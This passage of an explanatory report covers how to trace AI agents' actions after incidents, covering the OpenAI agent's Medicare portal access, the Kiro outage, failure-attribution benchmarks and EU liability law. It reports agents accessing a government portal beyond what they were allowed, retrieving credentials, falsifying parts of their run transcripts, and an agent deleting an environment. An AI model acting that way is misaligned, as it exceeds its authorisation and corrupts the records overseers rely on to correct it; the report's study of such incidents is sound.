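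Finding the company was easier than finding the individual agent. Many of OpenAI's research workloads had shared one credential for an internal service that supplied software packages, so the credential could not be used to distinguish between them. OpenAI removed it from new research workloads on 5 and 6 July, before the intrusion, so the sharing mainly makes it harder to reconstruct what agents had done earlier.

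OpenAI's published timeline goes back to April and often gives times to the minute, but it mostly refers to "agents" or "an agent" without identifying which one. OpenAI may have more precise identifiers internally. It had transcripts of the runs, although agents had falsified small parts of some of them.

### The Medicare portal: when nobody is looking

In June 2026, an experimental OpenAI model gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the sequence of events from emails and text messages that the Australian government tabled in parliament. It dates the access to 19 June, while The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) dates it to 18 June. The dates are consistent because 4 a.m. on 19 June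 in eastern Australia was still 18 June in universal time. An investigator who searched a log for only one date could miss the event if the log used the other time zone.

| Date, Australian Eastern Standard Time | Event | Days since access |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June, about 4–5 a.m. | The agent accesses the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the incident | 54 |
| 10 September, 2:42 a.m. | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency in charge of Medicare | 83 |
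| 11 September, 2:12 p.m. | The agency's security staff find the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the vulnerability | 88 |

During the first 54 days, OpenAI evidently had the records it needed to trace the access, but nobody had found the event in them. It was discovered when OpenAI reviewed earlier runs after the Hugging Face incident. If OpenAI had deleted its logs after 30 days, the evidence would have been gone by 19 July, a day before the company linked its agents to Hugging Face.

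Jose and Thomas (2026), in *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’*, report that government systems had not detected the access either, and that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese wanted investigators to examine why.

OpenAI had documented the incident but had not yet told the agency, so the next 29 days had little to do with traceability. When it did tell the agency, it emailed an address meant for security tips from the public, and the message went unread for almost 36 hours. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI admitted that it should have handled its response better.

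The available account of the run identifies the task more clearly than the person behind it. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying it had asked the model to research government spending on medicines for skin conditions, and that the model was supposed to use published statistics. The question came from a broad collection, so whoever started the run may never have read it. For a run like this, the decision record should name both the person who started the run and the person who approved the collection and its limits.

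OpenAI's findings also changed. In an email of 10 September, quoted by Information Age, OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials. In a later statement, reported by IT-Online, it listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. Early findings are often incomplete, so an investigator should date each one and keep the old version when a new one replaces it. Incomplete findings are not a good reason to delay a warning. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told the Australian inquiry in October that it is better to inform people "even with partial information", according to The Straits Times.

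Companies could choose whether to report such incidents. The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that the Australian government has accepted a review's recommendation to make reporting mandatory and plans to introduce legislation in 2027. A duty to report would shorten the delay after discovery, but it would do less to shorten the 54 days before discovery unless companies also had to look for incidents.

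### Kiro: the agent or the permissions?

The dispute over an outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, is about what counts as the cause. In February 2026, the Financial Times reported that one AWS service had gone down for 13 hours in December 2025 after engineers let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes. People familiar with the matter told the newspaper that the agent had decided to delete and recreate the environment it was working on.

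Amazon publicly rejected that explanation and blamed user error, specifically misconfigured access controls. It said the engineer had broader permissions than expected, that Kiro normally asks for authorisation before acting, and that the same problem could have occurred with any developer tool or a manual change.

Both accounts may be right, since the agent may have chosen the deletion and the permissions may have allowed it. Ezell and colleagues would call the choice a cognitive error and the excessive access a contextual factor. Amazon's argument explains why nothing stopped the deletion, but not why the agent chose it. The newspaper's account does not explain why the agent was able to go through with the deletion, and a bad plan does no damage if the agent lacks permission to carry it out.

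Neither account included the logs outsiders would need to judge the dispute. An investigator would want the engineer's instruction, the plan Kiro proposed, any approval request and the response, and both the intended and actual permissions. If the engineer had seen and approved a plan to delete the environment, Amazon's explanation would be much stronger. If the engineer had asked for a small repair and Kiro had deleted the environment without asking again, it would be hard to call the deletion only a user error.

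Amazon sells Kiro, so it has a commercial interest in blaming the permissions. But narrowing the permissions would be sensible whichever explanation is right, and Amazon could do it without settling the dispute. Similarly, the invoice company can block payments to unconfirmed accounts before anyone decides whether the document reader or the manager's instruction was more at fault.

### A traceability drill

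A company can test whether its records work before it has an incident by picking 20 completed actions at random and asking someone who did not build the system to trace each one to the person who authorised it. A survey would only measure managers' confidence in the records.

The company should pick the actions from the receiving systems, such as the bank's list of payments. If it picked them from the agents' own log, it could never select a payment that the log had missed. Some actions should be several months old, to test whether the evidence lasts as long as the company expects.

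The criteria for a successful trace have to be clear beforehand. A trace could count as successful only if it identifies the running copy of the agent, the source of each important value, and a person whose grant of authority covers the action, with a record for every link. A plausible guess counts as a failure, as does a trace that ends at a service account or "the finance team" rather than a person.

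Suppose 18 of the 20 traces succeed. The observed rate is 90%, but another sample of 20 might give a different result. One common way to calculate a 95% interval for the true rate is the Wilson formula, where *p* is the observed rate, *n* is the number of traces and *z* is 1.96:

```
interval = (p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)
         = (0.996 ± 0.163) / 1.192
         = about 0.70 to 0.97
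```

The true rate could therefore plausibly be as low as 70%. The same formula gives these results for other drills:

| Successful traces | Observed rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10 of 20 | 50% | 30–70% |
| 18 of 20 | 90% | 70–97% |
| 20 of 20 | 100% | 84–100% |
| 180 of 200 | 90% | 85–93% |

Twenty traces are enough to expose a bad system, but even if all twenty succeed, that doesn't prove that a company can trace 95% of its actions. A company that needs that assurance has to run a larger drill, or combine the results of several drills if the system has not changed much between them.

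A random sample will also contain mostly routine actions. If 1% of payments go to new accounts, a sample of 20 has an 18% chance of including at least one. The company should therefore draw a separate sample of risky actions and report its result on its own, because combining the two samples would distort the overall rate.

The success rate leaves out several things that matter in a real investigation:

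- **Time per trace.** The company should record the median and the longest time. A median of 30 minutes is little comfort if one trace took nine days because a vendor was slow to answer.
- **Where the chain broke.** Two failures at the same queue probably need one repair.
- **Wrong answers.** A trace can look complete and still lead to the wrong person. The company can include a few test actions whose origin it already knows, or have two people trace the same action separately.
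- **Dependence on one source.** The company should count how many traces rest entirely on what the agents' own programs reported.

The drill should sometimes begin with only what an outsider would know. The investigator might receive a time, an account number and the complaint "we never got our money", and have to find the run from there. The company can then separately time how long it takes to identify the agent and how long it takes to tell the people affected. In the Medicare case, telling the people affected took at least 29 days.

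## How well software finds the agent responsible for a failure

An investigator can trace the EUR 48,200 payment by hand because the run was short. Other runs have more than 100 steps (a step is one turn by one agent), and a company may have hundreds of failures to examine. Researchers have therefore tried to automate the search, a task they call failure attribution. A program must identify the responsible agent and the decisive step from the log of a failed run.

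### The Who&When benchmark

Much of this research uses Who&When, a benchmark that Zhang and colleagues released in 2025. It contains 184 failed runs, mostly of agents looking up information to answer questions. According to *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026), 58 of the runs come from Magentic-One, whose developers designed the agents' roles by hand, and 126 come from teams that the program CaptainAgent assembled automatically.

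A step is decisive if correcting it would have turned the failure into a success. If several steps qualify, the earliest one counts. With τ for the run, τ(i) for the same run after a correction at step i, and Z equal to 1 for a failure and 0 for a success, the definition is:

```
step i is decisive if Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ(i)) = 0
answer = the smallest such i, and the agent that acted at that step
```

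Experts labelled the runs in several rounds until they reached a consensus. They judged what a correction would have done, instead of rerunning the system to find out.

Zhang and colleagues tested three ways of asking a language model for the answer:

- **All at once:** the model gets the whole log and names the agent and the step.
- **Step by step:** the model gets one step at a time and stops at the first one it considers decisive.
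- **Binary search:** the model decides which half of the log contains the error, and repeats this with that half until one step remains.

For a log of 128 steps, these methods need one query, up to 128 queries and seven queries respectively.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) reports that the best original results were 53.5% for identifying the agent and 14.2% for identifying the step. The guide advises developers to keep people involved in failure attribution. In Liao and colleagues' comparison, the three methods did worse than chance on the CaptainAgent runs, finding between 15.9% and 17.8% of the decisive steps, while random guessing found 19.1%.

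Naming the responsible agent is easier than naming the step that failed, because one agent may act many times in a run. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out that a program can choose the wrong step and still name the right agent. But the agent's name alone is less useful, because a company that knows only that the document reader failed still has to find out which email or instruction it mishandled.

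### The scores in 2026

Later studies report much higher scores, partly on new benchmarks. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduced TraceElephant, a benchmark of 220 failed runs that records what each agent received as well as what it wrote. *Who&When Pro* has 12,326 failures. Its developers made each one by replaying part of a successful run exactly and then inserting an error. *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) and *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested trained programs on several benchmarks.

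| Benchmark | Runs in the test | Highest step accuracy in these studies | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, CaptainAgent | 126 | 50.0% (Liao and colleagues) | GPT-4o analyses the log |
| Who&When, Magentic-One | About 29 of 58 | 34.5% (Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues) | Trained program, set up with the other runs |
| TraceElephant | 220 | 33.3% (Chen and colleagues) | Full logs, replay, and the correct answer to the agents' task |
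| CORRECT-Error | About 1,113 of 2,226 | 61.8% (Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues) | Trained program, set up with the other runs |
| AFTraj-2K | 163 | 84.1% (Jin and colleagues) | Program trained on other runs from this benchmark |
| Who&When Pro | 1,251 | 91.4% (Jin and colleagues) | Program trained on other runs from this benchmark |

Scores on different benchmarks are not comparable. Random guessing finds 25.7% of the steps in Who&When Pro, but only about 6% in the Magentic-One runs of Who&When. General models also score higher on Who&When Pro. GPT-5.6 Luna, reading step by step, scored 63.6% on it, compared with 32.0% and 19.0% on the two parts of Who&When. The jump to 91.4% therefore reflects an easier test as well as training on similar errors.

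Even on the same benchmark, results depend heavily on who runs the test. CHIEF, a method that builds a graph of causes from the log, has these step scores on Who&When:

| Source of the score | Model | CaptainAgent runs | Magentic-One runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liao and colleagues' comparison | Not stated for this score | 45.6% | 29.3% |
| Jin and colleagues' test | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 39.8% | 24.1% |
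| Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues' test | GPT-4o | 25.9% | 14.9% |
| Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues' test | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 17.5% | 2.3% |

These differences are larger than most improvements that researchers claim. Liao and colleagues' method beat CHIEF by 3.45 percentage points on the Magentic-One runs, or two runs out of 58.

The benchmarks define "decisive" differently. For TraceElephant, Chen and colleagues look for the earliest point at which failure became inevitable, taking each agent's role into account. If a later agent was supposed to catch an error and missed it, they attribute the failure to that agent. Suppose the company had configured the checker to compare account numbers and it overlooked the difference. Who&When's definition would attribute the failure to the document reader if a warning from it would have stopped the payment, while TraceElephant's would attribute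 it to the checker.

### Why reading the log often fails

The most obvious error in a log is often a consequence of an earlier one. An agent that clicks the wrong link may spend the next ten steps on failed searches, each of which looks worse than the click. Chen and colleagues found that software located 52% of the decisive steps in the last third of Magentic-One runs, but only 8% of those in the first third. The invoice error would probably be hard to find too, because the account number entered the run early, when the document reader opened the email, and no later step looked wrong.

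Liao and colleagues try to correct for this by working back from the failure. Their software uses a model to map which steps used information from earlier ones, and to mark where errors arose, spread or were corrected. It also looks for loops in which agents repeat the same failed attempt. From these it selects up to four candidate steps, and the model judges whether repairing each one would have prevented the failure. Nobody reruns the agents to check these judgements. When the researchers removed the part of the software that traces errors through the run, step accuracy on the Magentic-One runs fell from 32.8% to 1.7%.

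### When logs are incomplete or missing

Chen and colleagues measured how much incomplete logs reduce accuracy by removing parts of the TraceElephant records:

| What the log contains | Agent accuracy | Step accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Full record | 66% | 30% |
| No agent inputs | 56% | 19% |
| No agent inputs and no description of the system | 54% | 17% |

They also examined the 184 runs in Who&When, which records only what agents wrote, and concluded that developers could not use those logs to reliably attribute at least 21% of the failures. In one case, rerunning the original system restored the missing inputs and largely resolved the ambiguity. But a rerun may produce different inputs from the original run, so a company should label anything it recovers this way as a reconstruction.

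Even the shortest of these logs shows which agent wrote each message. Without that record, investigators would have to identify the author from the text itself. A company could prepare for this by giving each agent's model its own watermark, a pattern in word choice that a program with the right key can detect. This could work for a long report, but not for a payment instruction, which consists of an amount and an account number and leaves no choice of words to carry a pattern. Separate credentials for each agent are a much better safeguard for such actions.

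### Replaying the run with one step changed

Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that reading a finished log can't distinguish a cause from something that merely happened alongside it. In one set of agent safety tests, 84.9% of the successful attacks came through replies from online services, but 84.6% of the classified test tasks delivered the attack that way, so the high share doesn't by itself show that agents handle such replies poorly.

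To establish a cause, they would restore the run at the moment in question, change one thing in what the agent sees, and let it continue. For the payment agent, the company could make any of these changes:

- Correct the history, by replacing the new account number with the one on file.
- Change the stated source, by labelling the same number as coming from an unverified email.
- Replace the earlier messages with neutral text of the same length, to test whether their content mattered.
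- Insert an error into a run that went well, to see whether it causes the same failure.

In an experiment that Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite, models were 23 to 93 percentage points more likely to explicitly correct a false claim when it appeared to come from a user, a tool or memory than when it appeared as their own thought.

A restored run can differ from the original if the saved state is incomplete. Pakhomov and Nijkamp, of Salesforce, saved a simulated run at 24 points, in a setting where tools failed at random. Copies restored from each point always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 cases when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved state had left out the position in the random number sequence that decided which tool calls failed. Once the researchers saved that too, every copy matched the original.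 The experiment involved no language model, and the differences never changed the final outcome, so it doesn't show how often an incomplete saved state would mislead a real investigation.

Before testing a change, a company should therefore replay the original run and check that the result matches the log. If a vendor hosts the model, an exact match may be impossible, and the company has to compare many reruns with and without the change. It also has to restore the agents' environment, including any files they changed. If the document reader had saved the wrong account in the supplier file, correcting only its message would leave the wrong account in the file, a situation that could never have occurred.

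Replay has raised benchmark scores only slightly so far. Chen and colleagues found that it increased step accuracy from 30.3% to 33.3% and agent accuracy from 65.9% to 66.7%, but they mostly replayed single steps. Replay is mainly useful for giving an investigator evidence about a particular failure, which a benchmark score can't provide.

### Programs trained to find the decisive step

Another approach is to train a program on failures whose cause is already known. *AgenTracer* created such examples by replaying failed runs and inserting faults into others. It then trained a fairly small model (8 billion parameters) on about 2,500 failures, according to *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026). Liao and colleagues list the model's step accuracy as 37.3% on the CaptainAgent runs and 20.7% on the Magentic-One runs.

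Jin and colleagues run the log through an open model and use the model's internal values instead of its written answer. A smaller network, trained on 1,496 failed and 1,044 successful runs, learns which patterns in those values mark a decisive step. Like Liu and colleagues' method for tracing data, theirs doesn't need access to the model that acted.

Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues avoid most of the labelling. Their program learns common patterns from failed runs in which nobody has marked the decisive step, and gives each step a score *S* that is higher when the step fits those patterns poorly. It then adds part of the later steps' scores to the earlier steps they drew on:

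```
new score(i) = S(i) + γ × B(i)
```

*B*(i) is the average score of the later steps, weighted by how much each drew on step i, and γ is a setting between 0 and 1. So a series of obvious errors raises the score of the step they all relied on. The researchers still used labelled runs, a fifth of each dataset, to choose the settings.

A company could train such a program on its own failures, and the program might then do better than the Who&When scores suggest. But the training would require many failures with reliable labels, and a company whose payments rarely go wrong won't have enough.

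### Dividing blame between two agents

All of these methods normally name one step, but some failures require two errors, and naming one agent is then partly arbitrary. Suppose again that the company had configured the checker to compare accounts. The money is misdirected only if the document reader leaves out a warning and the checker overlooks the difference.

The Shapley value, a method from game theory, divides an outcome according to what each participant adds. Let *v* be 1 if a given set of errors causes the failure and 0 if it doesn't. With R for the document reader's error and C for the checker's:

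```
v(none) = 0    v(R) = 0    v(C) = 0    v(R and C) = 1
```

The calculation adds the errors in every possible order and averages what each one contributes:

| Order | Added by the document reader | Added by the checker |
|---|---|---|
| Document reader, then checker | 0 | 1 |
| Checker, then document reader | 1 | 0 |
| Average | ½ | ½ |

Each agent gets half the blame because correcting either one would have prevented the loss. Who&When's rule would still select the document reader, but only because it acted earlier.

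A company also cannot tell from equal shares alone whether it has to repair one agent or both. If either error by itself had been enough to cause the loss, *v* would be 1 for R, for C and for both together, and the shares would again be ½ each. But correcting only one agent would not have prevented the loss, so no step would meet Who&When's definition of decisive.

The shares also depend on whom the investigator includes. If a clerk's mistake in the supplier file was a third necessary error, each share falls to a third. The calculation also takes much more computation as agents are added, because it needs the outcome for every combination of errors. Four agents have 16 combinations and ten have 1,024. With 20 runs of each to allow for chance, ten agents would need 20,480 runs.

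Experts disagree about real failures as well. For *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three experts independently marked every step they thought had contributed to failure in 289 logs. They differed in up to about 60% of cases, often because they had different ideas of how the agents should have approached the task. The paper concludes that models had scored badly on earlier benchmarks because those benchmarks accepted only one answer, not because the models lacked ability.

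That conclusion seems too strong. Marking every faulty step leaves more room for disagreement than choosing one. TraceElephant's experts had to choose one, and they agreed fairly well even before discussing their answers. Their agreement was 0.72 for agents and 0.64 for steps, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A program that finds the step 30% of the time is wrong more often than their disagreement can explain.

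### How accurate it would have to be

**Debugging.** A wrong answer wastes some of an engineer's time, but the engineer can test a suggested repair by rerunning the task, so a short list is useful even if the top choice is often wrong. Jin and colleagues' program ranked the decisive step first in 35.7% of TraceElephant's CaptainAgent runs and among its top five in 78.0%, although five guesses cover much of a short run. That is accurate enough to decide where to look first, but not to let software change the agents without a person checking, particularly since early errors are the hardest to find.

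**Discipline.** A company might want to sanction the employee who configured an agent, or penalise a vendor. The highest agent accuracy in Liao and colleagues' comparison is 74.1%, so acting on 100 results would mean blaming the wrong agent about 26 times. Even at 95%, one result in 20 would be wrong, which is too many if nobody checks each case. The errors may also be biased. *Verifying the Verifiers* reports that weaker models too often blamed a defective task when the agent was at fault. On the broader question of whether the task or the agent was at fault, the best model came close to human agreement (0.833 against 0.929, on a similar scale) when it could run code and tests. This is encouraging for software tasks, where tests can confirm an answer, but it doesn't show that software can choose the right person to sanction.

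An accuracy of 74% doesn't by itself show that a particular finding is more likely true than not, which is the test in many civil courts. The figure is an average over benchmark runs, and the probability for one particular payment could be much higher or lower. Pakhomov and Nijkamp would require either a replay of the failure in question or a method validated on representative cases that someone had checked by replay, with its uncertainty reported. They found no existing replay method that reports how closely its restored runs match the originals, as their standard requires. A court also has to apply the legal rules on multiple wrongdoers, which need not follow Shapley shares. For now, an expert witness could use such software to find the relevant step, but would have to prove that step's role in the failure from the records and from reruns that the other side can repeat.

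## What missing records mean for legal liability

When the real supplier asks for its EUR 48,200, the company will probably have to pay the invoice again. The supplier can use its own delivery note and bank statement to prove that it delivered the goods and never received the money, even if the agents' logs are missing. The company needs those logs if it wants to recover its loss from another business whose software contributed to the mistake.

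### Who might be liable

Suppose the company bought its agents from a vendor that built them on another developer's model, and an outside account-checking service wrongly confirmed the new account to the payment agent. The law differs between countries, but a business seeking compensation from another generally has to prove that the other broke a contract or failed to take reasonable care, and that this caused the loss.

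| Possible defendant | Likely claimant | What the claimant must prove | Record that would prove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company that used the agents | Supplier | It delivered the goods and nobody paid | The supplier's own papers |
| Maker of the agent software | Company | The software fell short of the contract, for example by dropping a warning, and this led to the payment | What the document reader received and passed on, and the software version |
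| Developer of the model | Company or software maker | The model made an error that the developer had a duty to prevent | The exact prompt and response, and the model version |
| Provider of the account-checking tool | Company | The service gave a wrong answer, and the payment agent relied on it | The question and reply at the tool gateway, and the service's own log |

The last three defendants can each blame someone else. The software maker might argue that the company never configured the checker to compare account numbers, and the model's developer might argue that its model correctly copied what was in the email. Without a record of the messages between the agents, the company may be able to show that something failed but not whose product failed. Since the claimant normally has the burden of proof, the missing record helps the defendants.

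### The EU Product Liability Directive

The European Union's Product Liability Directive (*Directive (EU) 2024/2853*, 2024) makes it easier for some claimants to prove their case. It holds manufacturers liable for defective products even if they were not careless. The claimant must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires.

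The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) counts software as a product. Its recitals add that this includes software in the cloud, and that the provider of an AI system counts as a manufacturer. Free and open-source software is exempt if nobody supplies it commercially, but a company that builds it into a commercial product can be liable for its defects.

The directive would not help anyone in the invoice example. Only natural persons can claim, and only for death or injury, damage to property they don't use exclusively for work, or loss of data they don't use for work. The recitals exclude pure economic loss, so even a self-employed supplier could not claim the missing EUR 48,200 under the directive.

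It would apply if the same vendor sold a household assistant made up of several agents, and one of them deleted a customer's family photographs while tidying her files. She could claim the cost of recovering them, but would have no financial loss if a free backup existed.

Under Article 9, she first has to present enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible. If she then requests it, the court must order the vendor to disclose relevant evidence "at the defendant's disposal", as far as this is necessary and proportionate. The court can protect trade secrets and require the vendor to present the evidence in an understandable form.

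Article 10 then makes the court presume that the product was defective in any of these cases:

- The vendor fails to disclose the relevant evidence.
- The product breaks a mandatory safety rule that is meant to prevent this kind of damage.
- The product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.

If the defect is established and the damage is of a kind that such a defect typically causes, the court must also presume that the defect caused the damage.

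Another presumption applies in difficult cases. If the customer faces "excessive difficulties" in proving her case despite the disclosure, particularly because of technical complexity, she only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely. She doesn't have to explain how the AI system works to show that she faces these difficulties. The vendor can rebut any of these presumptions, but only with evidence.

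### If there is no log to disclose

The effect of a missing log depends on why it is missing. If the vendor has the log and withholds it, the court must presume a defect. Under the recitals, the court should also presume a defect if the product lacked a logging capability that the law required. This second presumption will rarely apply to agents, because the AI Act requires logging only for high-risk systems.

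If no law required a log and the software never created one, the vendor can truthfully say it has nothing to disclose. A court can order a company to compile a new document from existing evidence, such as a readable timeline of a run, but that document can't include messages the software never stored. The customer would then have to rely on the rule for difficult cases. She could argue that the missing log is one of her difficulties, since the directive mentions technical complexity only as an example. Courts have not yet decided whether that is enough.

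The directive is less clear about a log the vendor has deleted. The customer could argue that deletion amounts to a failure to disclose, and the vendor could reply that the log was no longer at its disposal. The answer may depend on national rules on destroyed evidence.

Ordinary deletion schedules make this a practical problem. A claimant has three years to sue from when she knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and the company responsible. The right to compensation normally ends 10 years after the product reached the market, or 25 years for some injuries that are slow to appear. A log kept only for the AI Act's six-month minimum could be deleted long before the claim. Data protection law makes it hard to keep every prompt for 10 years, but a vendor could keep software versions and settings for the whole period.

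### When the new rules apply

The directive covers products that reach the market or enter service from 9 December 2026. Earlier products stay under the old rules. An agent sold in 2025 might still come under the new rules if an update substantially modifies it, because the recitals treat such a product as new from the date of the modification. The vendor would need a dated record of its updates to show which rules apply.

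EU countries are behind schedule in writing the directive into national law. According to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), by late summer Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, 12 of the 27 countries had prepared drafts, and five had made no known public progress. Germany has since published its law. In November, Eversheds Sutherland still expected many countries to miss the deadline (*Same Rules; Different Routes*, 2026). A directive is addressed to governments, so in countries that miss the deadline, a claimant suing a private company will probably have to use the old law for now.

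The national laws also differ. Finland and Sweden plan to lower the "excessive difficulties" threshold, which Reed Smith thinks may conflict with the directive. A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026) explains that German courts will be able to order disclosure from companies outside the lawsuit, including suppliers and software providers. This could give a claimant the log of a tool that an agent called. But an outside company can refuse to reveal its own trade secrets, and its refusal doesn't create a presumption against the defendant.

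### Several developers, one loss

If the vendor and the model's developer are jointly and severally liable for the lost photographs, the customer can claim the full amount from either. Suppose recovering the photographs costs EUR 3,000 and she collects it all from the vendor. The vendor can then seek a contribution from the developer under national law, but it has to show what part the model played in the loss. Without a record of the handoff between its software and the model, the vendor may have to bear the whole EUR 3,000.

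The vendor is liable for a defective component, such as an outside tool, only if the component was within the vendor's control. Under the recitals, a manufacturer doesn't consent to a connection merely by making it technically possible. If the customer connected a photo-sorting tool herself, the vendor could argue that only the tool's maker is liable. A log of who connected the tool, and when, could be decisive.

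A component maker can also avoid liability by proving that the fault lies in the design of the larger product. The model's developer might blame the standing instructions that the vendor wrote for the agents, but it would need a copy of them to prove this.

Missing records therefore help different parties in different disputes:

| Claim | Who benefits if there is no log? |
|---|---|
| Supplier against the company that used the agents | Nobody, because the supplier has its own proof |
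| That company against a vendor, model developer or tool provider | The defendant |
| Injured consumer against a manufacturer, with a presumption | The consumer, because the manufacturer can't rebut it |
| Injured consumer against a manufacturer, without a presumption | The manufacturer |
| Manufacturer seeking a contribution from another developer | The other developer |

### Do victims need a record of every handoff?

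In a June 2026 post for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, Anita Srinivasan, then a law student, argues that courts can't divide fault among several developers without a record of what passed between their agents. In her example, company X's agent hands a task to company Y's agent, which calls company Z's, and the interaction among the three causes harm.

She examines three legal doctrines. Rules on component parts are based on the assumption that a manufacturer chose the parts beforehand, but an orchestrator may choose other companies' agents during a run. Under respondeat superior, an employer or other principal is liable for what others do on its behalf. This doctrine requires a principal who authorised the action, and it is possible that nobody chose this combination of agents. Rules on joint wrongdoers could apply, but the claimant would have to show what each company contributed.

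Srinivasan therefore wants the law to require a record of every handoff, listing the agent, its instructions, its output and its developer. She also proposes a standard for agent identity and explicit rules for dividing liability. One possible rule is to presume that the orchestrator's developer is primarily responsible.

That last proposal weakens the case for the first, at least for the victim. If the law presumes that the orchestrator's developer is responsible, the victim can claim without the handoff records, and the developer needs them instead. Joint and several liability has a similar effect once the victim has shown that the companies are liable. Srinivasan also doesn't cite a lawsuit that failed because a handoff record was missing.

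She points out that California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. She adds that the law doesn't settle which company in a chain this affects. The quoted wording seems broad enough to cover all three companies in her example, but each could still argue that another company's agent caused the harm, so her point about evidence stands.

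Victims often don't have to sue a developer. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian small claims case before the Civil Resolution Tribunal, Jake Moffatt had asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares after a death in the family. The chatbot said customers could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after travelling. Another page on the website excluded applications after travel, and Air Canada refused the refund.

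Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for the information its chatbot gave. The tribunal rejected this because the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The airline provided no information about the nature of the chatbot, but the tribunal could decide the case without it because Moffatt had a screenshot of the answer and an Air Canada employee had already admitted that the wording was misleading. The tribunal awarded CAD 650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

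The tribunal also drew an adverse inference against Air Canada, meaning it assumed that the evidence the airline failed to produce would not have helped the airline. The inference concerned the price of the reduced fare, which Air Canada was best placed to prove, and not the chatbot's logs. A court might reason the same way about a company that could have produced its agents' records and did not.

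Business Law Today cautions that *Moffatt* is not a court decision. The case also involved one chatbot on one company's website, and Moffatt could prove what the chatbot had told him. Ropes & Gray cites the case as an example of treating an AI system as an extension of the business that uses it, but expects responsibility to be harder to attribute when agents act autonomously.

Srinivasan's argument is therefore strongest when the company that used the agents has already compensated the victim and wants to recover the money from a developer. A victim needs the handoff records mainly if that company is bankrupt, can't be identified or has a good defence.

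### The incentive not to log

A detailed log can also be used against its owner. In the decision record for the invoice payment, the account's confirmation field is empty and the result is "allowed". If the company sued the software maker, the maker could use this entry to argue that the company's own rules let the payment through. Spencer Fane's *Prompts and Production* advises businesses to assume that a court can order them to hand over employees' prompts, the model's outputs and system logs.

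Courts can limit which AI records a party must produce. Arnold & Porter's *Courts Are Starting to Define What AI Discovery Means* (2025) describes how a New York court, in the copyright case against OpenAI, refused to make The New York Times produce tens of thousands of entries from its internal AI tool. The court considered them irrelevant to the main dispute and too expensive to review.

Deleting unfavorable logs is risky once a dispute is likely. In US federal courts, the duty to preserve evidence begins when a party knows or reasonably should know that litigation is coming, as Subject to Inquiry's *New Frontiers in Spoliation* (2026) explains. If a party loses electronic evidence because it failed to take reasonable steps to preserve that evidence, the court can order measures to repair the harm to the other side. If the party intended to deprive the other side of the evidence, the court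 can tell the jury to presume the evidence was unfavorable to that party, dismiss the claim or enter judgment against that party.

If the invoice dispute came before such a court, the duty would probably begin no later than 1 October, when the supplier complained. An inbox that routinely deletes emails after 14 days would have deleted the fraudulent email on 24 September, which the company could probably defend. An automatic deletion on 5 October would be much harder to defend. K&L Gates' *Litigation Minute* (2026) warns that some AI tools delete data quickly or store it only in audit logs that someone has to configure, so records may disappear before the lawyers know they exist.

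A court can also order a company to stop routine deletion, as one did in May 2025 when it ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs. But the duty to preserve evidence does not require companies to create records. A company that never recorded its agents' messages has destroyed nothing, so these rules discourage deletion much more than they encourage logging.

The incentive not to log is probably strongest for model developers and tool providers, because a business suing them has to prove their part in the loss. It is weakest for the company that uses the agents, which often has to pay anyway and then needs the records to recover its money. A log can also show that its owner is not liable. The Bundestag's *Novelle des Produkthaftungsrechts unterschiedlich bewertet* (2026) reports on a hearing at which the law professor Gerhard Wagner said he expected the new disclosure rules to encourage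 defendants to show their evidence before a lawsuit, to deter hopeless claims.

### Getting access to a supplier's logs

A company that uses other firms' software should secure access to their logs by contract, before anything goes wrong. Reed Smith advise companies to check that their supplier contracts provide the information they may need to defend a claim under the directive. For the account-checking service in the invoice example, the contract could include these terms:

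- **Content.** The service records the trace identifier, the question, the answer, the database it searched and its software version.
- **Retention.** It keeps these records for an agreed period, long enough for errors to come to light.
- **Preservation.** It suspends deletion within one working day of a notice from the company.
- **Delivery.** It hands over the records in a readable format within five working days.
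- **Subcontractors.** It requires the same of any other service it calls.

The contract also has to deal with a supplier that can't produce the records. Otherwise the company would have to prove a loss from the missing log as well as from the payment. A clause could read:

> If the Supplier cannot produce its record of a call, the parties will presume that the Supplier's answer was wrong, unless the Supplier proves otherwise.

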